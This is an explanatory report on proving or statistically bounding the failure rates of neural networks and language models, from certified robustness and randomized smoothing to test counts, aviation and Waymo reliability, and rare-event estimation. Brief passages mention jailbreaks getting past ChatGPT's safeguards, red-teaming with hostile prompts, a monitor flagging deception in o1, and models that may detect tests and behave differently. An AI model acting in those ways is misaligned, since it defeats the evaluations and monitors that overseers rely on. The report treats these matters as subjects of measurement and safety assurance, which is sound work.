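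The networks in the contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Participating teams and outside groups proposed them as tasks, and the programs did not necessarily solve them all. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are particularly hard to verify. For one set of tasks, the α,β-CROWN team cut two image-classifying transformers down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. These small transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The contest's sentence classifier had 4,000 parameters.

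### Networks built for proof

Developers can also design a network so that proofs about it are easy. A function has a Lipschitz constant *K* if moving the input by a distance *r* never changes the output by more than *Kr*. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score *f*(*x*), and *f* has Lipschitz constant *K*, then no change to the input smaller than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can alter its choice.

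Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid *K*, but it is usually far too high. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.1, the product is 21, and the guaranteed distance shrinks by the same factor. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks in which every layer has a constant of 1. The largest has 2 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as earlier networks of this kind in the paper's comparison. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. For 22.4% of images, it was both correct and provably stable within a distance of 1. A version trained for a distance of 0.14 reached 57.0% and 41.2%.

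The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each color value on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Within a distance of 1, an attacker could change one value from 0 to 1 or change every value by 1/388, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph.

### Smoothing an existing network

Randomized smoothing needs no special design. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share *p* of noisy copies falls in the winning class, and *p* is more than half, the vote cannot change within a distance of

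*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into sigmas. With a σ of 0.5 and a *p* of 90%, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The formula works because moving the image by one σ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by one σ, and this can reduce the winner's share by at most one sigma on the bell curve.

The software has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 agree, the true *p* could be as low as 99.93%, so *R* cannot exceed about 3.2σ. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that their classifiers labeled correctly with a guarantee out to each distance.

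| Noise (σ) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognize. The last row shows Sun, Mao and Vechev's method, which uses a second smoothed network to pick the noise level. The first two rows show an earlier method that removes most of the noise with a second pretrained network before classifying. It comes from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which had reached 71% at a distance of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 74%, but on only 100 images, so the standard error is about 4 points.

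At a distance of 1, smoothing certified 52.4% of images, more than twice the share that Hu and colleagues could prove. It used two networks, with 552 million and 305 million parameters, neither designed for proof. But each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and every classification takes many runs. On a dataset of much smaller images, certifying one image took 14 seconds on a single graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times faster.

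Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against reading too much into such certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the classification cannot change, but the classification may already be wrong, and an image that an attacker has altered can also receive a certificate. A classifier that gave every image the same label would receive certificates for all of them. Certificates also cover only the kind of change they were designed for, which usually excludes rotation. Cullen and colleagues answer the argument that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards. Their criticism does not invalidate the mathematics, but the mathematics proves less than a buyer might assume.

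### Why language has no box

Prompts have no parameters with limits, so a developer needs some other way to define a bounded set. One option is all prompts that differ from a given one in at most a few tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt has about 5 million variants with one token changed and 12 trillion with two changed. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists several projects that use sampling or smoothing to certify language models against token changes.

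Such a set works poorly for language. A tiny change to a photograph of a cat doesn't change the right label, but adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, and a paraphrase that shares no words with the original may have the same right answer. The set therefore includes some prompts that call for different behavior and omits some that call for the same behavior.

A developer also cannot shorten the list of prompts by keeping only the worst cases, as engineers do with corners, because no known direction of change makes every prompt worse. Even for temperature, a single number, neither the high end nor the low end was consistently worse in Broadwater's tests. Verification also needs an exact definition of failure. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so a proof can only cover whatever test the developer has chosen.

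### Red-teaming as a search for corners

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. One success proves that a failure exists, and anyone can check it by running the same prompt again, several times if the failure is random. Likewise, when two programs in the verification contest disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if the program claiming it supplies an input that demonstrates it.

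A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Cullen and colleagues review the history of image classification, where adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defenses that did well against fixed tests.

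The more likely a search was to find an existing flaw, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 9% if the search would find the flaw nine times in ten, but only to 47% if it would find it one time in ten. Developers rarely know this detection rate. They could estimate it by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the testers find, but real flaws may be harder to find.

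A computer search has the same weakness unless it covers the whole set. SobolBox, a contest entry, tries inputs spread evenly over the box, then adjusts them to make the outputs as extreme as possible. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, a result its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound."

### Robust to all but a small fraction

Between the worst case and the average lies the claim that a model withstands all but a small fraction of changes. For an input *x* and a random change δ, this means

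P(the model fails on *x* + δ) ≤ ρ,

where ρ might be 0.001. This is Webb and colleagues' failure-rate claim applied to the neighborhood of one input. A developer can test it by sampling on a network of any size. One program in the contest, NNV, has an option of this kind for networks that are too large for its exact methods. It uses conformal prediction, which calculates from a sample of outputs a range that should contain a stated share of new ones.

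Random changes are a poor test of resistance to deliberate attacks, though. Noise with a σ of 0.5 typically moves an image of 150,528 values by 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194 units. If 90% of the noisy copies keep their class, the smoothing formula gives no guarantee against a deliberate change of more than 0.64 units. A classifier can therefore withstand most random changes and still fail under a deliberate change about 300 times smaller.

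For a language model, a developer could bound the elicitation probability *q*(*x*) on each prompt and allow a small share of prompts to exceed the bound:

P(*q*(*x*) > τ) ≤ ρ,

where the probability covers prompts drawn from a stated distribution. With a τ of 1% and a ρ of 0.1%, the model would fail more than once in 100 draws on at most one prompt in 1,000. Unlike a plain average, this claim limits how many prompts can fail nearly every time. It offers no protection on the remaining prompts, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

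### Certain bounds for one prompt

Sampling can bound *q*(*x*) only with a stated confidence, but two recent methods calculate bounds that are certain. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Its program follows a branch until a chosen test labels the text harmful, then adds the probability of the whole branch to a running total, since any continuation of a harmful text also counts as harmful. The total is a lower bound on *q*(*x*) because the program explores only part of the tree.

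The program compares the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless replies, then speeds up the search by favoring probable branches that resemble the harmful ones. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search takes longer but the bound is still true. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, the program generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 6 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies, so it could show only that the probability was below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

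A lower bound on a model's failure rate can prove that the rate exceeds a permitted limit, but it cannot prove that the rate stays within that limit. The result also depends on the test for harm, which in most of these experiments was a short list of keywords.

Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability from both sides. Their program, BEAVER, always works next on the most probable reply that it has not yet resolved. If *B* is the total probability of the replies it has confirmed as failures and *U* is the probability of everything still unresolved, then

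*B* ≤ *q*(*x*) ≤ *B* + *U*.

If 5% is confirmed and 15% is unresolved, for example, *q*(*x*) must lie between 5% and 20%. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, adding hostile instructions to each prompt. They called a prompt risky if the model's failure probability was above 10% and safe otherwise. On the task of completing code without security flaws, the program left 40% to 54% of prompts undecided, depending on the model, after about two minutes on each.

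They also combined these guaranteed bounds with ordinary sampling of prompts. In a task about leaking email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their distribution were risky for every model. The paper's introduction applies that figure to all three tasks, but its results go as low as 14% for toxic text.

The main obstacle is the length of replies, which Wadhwa and colleagues capped at 16 or 32 tokens. In their longer tasks, the program ignored any reply whose probability had fallen to 0.001 or less. Even if a model gave its most likely token a probability of 90% at every step, its most likely reply would fall below that limit after 66 tokens. Longer replies would stay unresolved unless they failed the test early on. The program also needs the model's token probabilities, which users of a commercial service may not have, and its bounds hold only at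 temperature 1. Both methods analyze one prompt at a time, so neither can show that a model is safe on every prompt in a set.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that tests alone cannot show that they do. Testing relies on the assumption that the test inputs resemble those in use. That assumption fails if the world changes, or if a model detects the test and behaves differently.

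They propose building systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

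Chip sign-off already has this structure, with a circuit simulator, a timing specification and a program that compares them. Engineers can trust the result because they have measured the factory's transistors, although it can still be misleading if the simulator leaves out the wires, as *OpenYield* found. The world model for a chatbot would have to predict what people do with the chatbot's answers, and a proof cannot show what the world model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to overestimate the danger. Overestimating has the same drawback as a pessimistic corner, since the verifier would reject some safe systems.

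The specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. That protects against a mistake in one specification but not an omission they all share. Cullen and colleagues were writing about classifiers, but their worry about the word "guarantee" applies here too, because few users would check which world model and specification a proof assumed.

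Size may be less of an obstacle than the contest results suggest. Under the proposal, the guarantee would cover the whole system, including the software and hardware around the AI model. Developers might therefore verify a small program that checks each action before it takes effect, instead of a network with billions of parameters. This would suit jobs with limits that engineers can write down. For example, one set of contest tasks concerns networks that predict settings for a power grid, where voltages and power flows must stay within fixed ranges. Nobody has written a comparable list of limits for open-ended advice.

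## How many tests does a stated failure rate require?

A developer who can't prove that a model never fails can run it many times and count the failures. The best possible result is a clean one, with no failures at all, but the failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

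(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.15%. A bound of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion clean tests. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If a model's true failure rate were above 0.15%, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would produce no failures. The probability that a particular model meets the limit also depends on how many of the models tested exceed it.

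### When a test fails

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of failures. If *k* of *n* tests failed, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. For small rates the bound is about 4.7/*n* after one failure, 6.3/*n* after two and 17/*n* after ten. One failure in 2,000 tests therefore raises the bound from 0.15% to 0.24%. To get back to 0.15%, the tester needs about 3,160 tests with no second failure.

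The tester should choose the number of tests in advance, though. Suppose a tester plans to stop after 2,000 tests if none fail, and otherwise to continue to 3,160 and allow one failure in total. A model that fails at exactly 0.15% would pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound. With at least 95% confidence, the true rate exceeds the observed one by no more than

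√(ln 20 / 2*n*) ≈ 1.22/√*n*.

After 2,000 tests with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 2.7%, which is 18 times the exact bound. The inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial marks, but it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. The table gives the number of tests required for four limits on the failure rate.

| Limit on the failure rate | Exact, no failures | Exact, one failure | Hoeffding, no failures |
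|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 15,000 |
| 0.15% | 2,000 | 3,160 | 670,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 150 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good models. If the limit is a 0.1% failure rate, a model that fails at a third of that rate gets through 3,000 tests without a failure only 37% of the time. Running more tests can protect the developer from this without weakening protection for the public. If the plan allows up to ten failures in 17,000 tests, the better model passes 97% of the time, and a model at the limit is about as likely to pass as before.

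### What the numbers assume

All these figures assume independent tests, and repeating the same prompts breaks that assumption. If a tester runs 100 prompts 20 times each, and the model always either passes or fails a given prompt, the 2,000 results contain only 100 independent ones. The bound is then about 3% instead of 0.15%.

The tests must also come from the deployment distribution, and the model must stay the same. A developer who finds a failure and retrains the model has a new model with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failures.

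Finally, the bound on the failure rate depends on how accurately each result is judged. If an automated judge misses one failure in five at random, 2,000 clean tests support an upper bound of 0.19%, but they support no bound on a category of failure that the judge always misses.

### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known arguments about these limits come from aviation, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, one copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence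 that the system meets the target would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took a program from an earlier experiment and fitted a trend to its failure rate as its developers removed bugs. According to the trend, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In their example, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the program's average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

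They also ask what a clean record implies about the future. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. The chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An observer who initially considers every value of λ equally plausible, and then sees *t*₀ clean hours, should assign λ the probability density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging over λ gives

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀ e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

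When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours support only even odds of another thousand. The chance of 10,000 more clean hours is 9%, and the chance of a million more is 0.1%. An observer with no other evidence must see a billion clean hours to have even odds of a billion more.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They considered this exception of little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

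A language model that gives short answers may come closer to the exception, because a developer can run many copies at once. At the price Broadwater paid for short answers, 3 billion of them would cost roughly $250,000. But if the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, somebody would have to recheck 300,000 answers. If each test were an agent task that cost a dollar, 3 billion tests would cost $3 billion.

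Littlewood and Strigini observed a similar change in ordinary software in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that judged the results often limited confidence. They also rejected the claim, often attributed to them, that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

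### From test drives to driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark for self-driving cars. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

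That is the best case. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of the two aviation papers, both published more than two decades earlier.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it does not answer their question. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and its human benchmark covers city streets but not freeways, so the death rate there may differ from the national one. A single death would also raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

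The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

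These results apply only to the roads in the sample. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A bound on the current software's failure rate also requires miles driven with that software, or a reason to think that updates have not made the software worse.

Kalra and Paddock's warning was about proving safety before release, but Waymo collected most of its evidence after release, while carrying passengers. Its total mileage grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take over 40 years.

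### Evidence from before the test

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer tests, but it is hard to express that trust without exaggerating it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion." Many prior distributions (assignments of probability to the possible failure rates) fit that statement. The assessor updates all of them on the test results and uses the least favorable answer.

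Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive that answer for the chance that a program will handle its next *m* requests without failure. Given the 90% belief above and 2,000 clean tests, the least favorable prior for the next 2,000 requests puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate of about one in 2,800. A program with that rate has a 49% chance of passing all 2,000 tests but could easily fail later, whereas a program with a much higher rate would have failed the tests. Even under this prior, the chance that the next 2,000 requests all succeed is at least 97%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer.

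The table shows the effect of the assessor's initial confidence that failures are too rare to matter. The second column applies Bayes' rule with all remaining doubt placed just above a limit of 0.1%. The third uses Salako and Muhammad's result.

| Initial confidence | Clean tests for 95% confidence in a rate below 0.1% | Lowest chance of an equally long clean future |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 | 48% |
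| 50% | 2,940 | 83% |
| 90% | 750 | 97% |
| 95% | None | 99% |

In the last row, the confidence comes entirely from the initial belief. The same happens when the claim covers far more requests than were tested. After 2,000 clean tests, an assessor who started at 90% can be only about 90% confident of 2 million clean requests. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about a claimed average life of around a million hours. A thousand hours of testing can support that claim only if the assessor more or less believed it beforehand.

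The prior evidence therefore has to be strong and concern the right system. Salako and Muhammad list long successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process as examples of such evidence. A good process supports only modest claims. If all *n* earlier products of a process met their target, and the assessor knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the resemblance.

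Such priors are hard to justify for language models. Chang and colleagues found that retraining with the same recipe often changed which attack worked best, so even a closely related model's test results may be a poor guide. Littlewood and Strigini regard good engineering practice as evidence that a program may have no faults. That is a reasonable hope for a short shutdown program in a power plant, but not for a chatbot that already fails some of its tests.

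When prior evidence is weak, doubt about whether tests are independent can make additional clean runs lower confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which this happens to a conservative assessor. If the assessor can't rule out that one success makes the next more likely, a very long clean record may fit a mediocre system with correlated tests better than a good system. However, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who doubts independence can sometimes reach nearly the same confidence as one who assumes it.

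### Certificates for AI models

Recent certification schemes for AI apply these bounds to prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which a tester defines a distribution of prompts as a graph. To test long conversations, the tester uses a graph in which each node is a harmful question and edges connect questions with related meanings. The program draws a random path through the graph and asks the model the questions in that order. It repeats this with independent paths, counts the acceptable results and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval.

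With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenes of right turns in the rain. They also combined sampling with BEAVER, the program that bounds the failure probability on one prompt, and found that the language model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address when given hostile prompts.

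Both results show that a model is bad, which takes far fewer tests than showing that one is good. If 29 tests out of 29 fail, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is above 90%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. The certificates also apply only to the distribution that the tester wrote, which may differ from the one users produce.

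*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a regulatory scheme in which a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A program called RoMA then takes one input to a classifier, makes many small random changes to it, and records the classifier's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often a wrong answer would exceed a set confidence level. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

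RoMA can estimate failure rates too low to count directly because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl report that it came within 1% of exact calculations on networks with 300 neurons. They acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, for example for language models with typing errors in their prompts. RoMA covers only random changes, not deliberate attacks.

The paper calls its result a "definitive" upper bound and cites aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ as a model, but the Hoeffding step makes a bound close to that limit impractical. With 1,000 inputs, the step adds a margin of about 4 percentage points, and reducing the margin to 10⁻⁹ would take 1.5 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

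Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification of this kind the strongest guarantee available for real language models. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, say that testing a model from the outside gives "very low confidence." Both assessments can be right. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a critical system shouldn't depend on the model alone, and they recommend adding a guard, a simpler and thoroughly checked program that monitors the model's behavior. They argue that reaching failure rates such as 10⁻⁹ per hour takes different engineering methods, not just more of the usual effort.

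Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed when a simulator and a known input distribution are available. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes using it on a car's cruise control and a drone, and states that the resulting bound holds only if the simulator and the distribution are realistic.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

A tester can also need fewer tests by proving part of the claim. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), Ray and Thakkar combine proof and sampling for ordinary programs. Their example is a safety monitor that takes a whole number as input. Most inputs are small, and only 0.57% are 50 or above. The monitor always reports "safe" for inputs below 50. At 50 or above, it may fail if the input meets a complicated condition that the proof software can't analyze.

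Their tool, DiSE, first runs a few random inputs and notes which branches of the program they follow. It then proves that every input below 50 gives the right result, which settles 99.43% of the probability without further tests. It draws the remaining samples only from inputs of 50 or above. If a share *w* of the probability remains unproved and *n* tests there are clean, the bound on the overall failure rate is

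*w* × 3/*n*.

With 2,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is about 9 in a million instead of 0.15%. Showing a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take 17 million tests instead of 3 billion. On suitable programs, Ray and Thakkar report needing up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. Their intervals also stay valid whenever the tool stops, which avoids the error that comes from extending a test after a failure.

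Like chip sign-off, DiSE combines a bound with a failure rate, but it can't yet do so for a language model on its own. It treats a program's randomness as one more input. Inputs must be whole numbers with a known probability formula, and users' requests have no such formula. DiSE needs fewer tests only where proof software can settle most of the inputs.

A guard around the model may be a better candidate. Suppose an agent can do a certain kind of harm only by making a payment, and a verified guard blocks payments in all but 1% of tasks. The tester could then sample only from that 1% and would need a hundredth as many tests for the same bound on the failure rate. The 1% would still be an estimate, and if users began asking for payments twice as often, the bound would double.

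## Can rare model failures be measured without waiting for them?

Developers mostly measure rare failures by running a model many times and counting how often it fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's models. A monitor for deception checked o1's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of the answers, or about 170, which is enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely. In another evaluation, testers ran a version of o4-mini 2,800 times and saw none of the misconduct they were looking for. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

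Memory designers avoid this problem by making failures common and then correcting for the change. Researchers have applied similar statistics to language models since at least 2024 and published several new methods in 2026. They alter the inputs or the model, or multiply the runs that seem headed for failure. Most of their methods estimate the elicitation probability *q*(*x*) of one fixed prompt, so they do not give a failure rate over everything users send.

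### Sampling the inputs that tend to fail

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school arithmetic problems written as templates, with blanks for names and numbers that give about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered on particular values. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was run with low reasoning effort, and about 82% of its failures on a problem about colored golf balls occurred when 2/7 of the balls were blue. In one case it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

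Their program uses this clustering to choose a proposal distribution by the cross-entropy method. It first draws every value equally often and records which values appear in the problems the model gets wrong. It then makes those values more likely, draws again, and repeats this for ten rounds. The program keeps a share of the original distribution in the mixture to limit the weights, as memory designers do. Kim and colleagues can calculate the weights exactly because they wrote the input distribution themselves, which a tester can't do for users' requests.

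In the best case, the program needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. This was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where it repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. In most other cases, the program cut the number of runs by a factor of 1 to 17. Even if 82% of failures come from so few problems that sampling them heavily adds almost no runs, the other 18% are still scattered among all the remaining problems. The tester therefore needs at least 18% as many runs as before, so the number of runs falls by a factor of at most 1/0.18, or about 5.6. For gpt-oss-20b on the golf-ball problem, the reported factors were between 2.4 and 5.4.

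The savings also depend on majority voting. Kim and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. On Gemini's best template, the saving was 156-fold with 16 votes, about threefold with eight and almost nothing with four. Voting removes most random failures and leaves the systematic ones, which cluster. A product that gives one answer per question has both kinds of failure, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well there.

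The program also can't improve on uniform sampling until it has found some failures. It adjusts each blank separately, so if a model fails on two particular pairs of numbers, the program will also sample the two pairs made by mixing their numbers more often, even though the model may do well on them. "Five nines" in the title means 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000, but the program could precisely measure only failure rates of around one in 10,000 or higher.

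### Sampling from an altered model

A tester who keeps the prompt fixed needs only the probabilities of the model's outputs, which the model supplies, and doesn't need a formula for how likely each user request is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses importance sampling on the outputs. It draws answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

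As in memory design, the method works poorly in many dimensions. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, each token multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.01. The total factor is 2.7 for a 100-token answer, which is harmless, but 22,000 for a 1,000-token answer.

Angell and colleagues limit the problem by returning to the original model after the first part of the answer, so the later tokens add nothing to the weight. They can also mix the two models at each token, which caps the ratio for each token. If each model has an equal share, the cap is 2, but the product over 100 tokens can still reach 2¹⁰⁰.

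They tested five open-weight models, most of them with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. They first sent each request to the models repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random draws per request. An automated judge classified the answers, and even rare errors could inflate the second figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if every answer were harmless. The judge's actual false-alarm rate was probably lower, since it flagged answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, on only 17.9% of requests.

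The estimates from the altered models used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched the counts from 10,000 draws. But a failure with a rate of one in 10,000 appears only once on average in 10,000 draws, and Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no failures in those draws. Their comparison therefore can't verify the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4.

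The estimate for a request changed greatly when another model reworded it. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% in the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack. An accurate *q*(*x*) for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues extrapolate from estimates for many wordings to forecast the worst unseen one.

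Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, obtain the altered model by training it in many small steps. Their analysis separates the two things that such a model must do. If a share *r* of its outputs are failures, the squared relative error after *N* draws is

(1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*].

*D* measures how unevenly the alteration has amplified the different ways of failing. It is zero if every failing output has become more likely by the same factor. When *r* is one half, getting the error down to 10% takes 100 draws if *D* is zero and 1,900 if *D* is 9. Training that only raises *r* tends to concentrate on the failures it finds first, which raises *D*. The program therefore penalizes the altered model for moving too far from the original.

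Yang and colleagues checked their estimates for failure rates as low as one in a billion, far too low to measure by counting failures. They could do this because their failures were artificial. In the main test, a failure meant that a chosen token appeared anywhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. The model's probability of choosing that token is available at every step, even when the token doesn't appear, and adding up these probabilities over ordinary runs gives the true rate with an error of about 1%.

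On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, 128 draws from the trained proposal usually gave the right order of magnitude. For rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less compute than plain sampling, including training.

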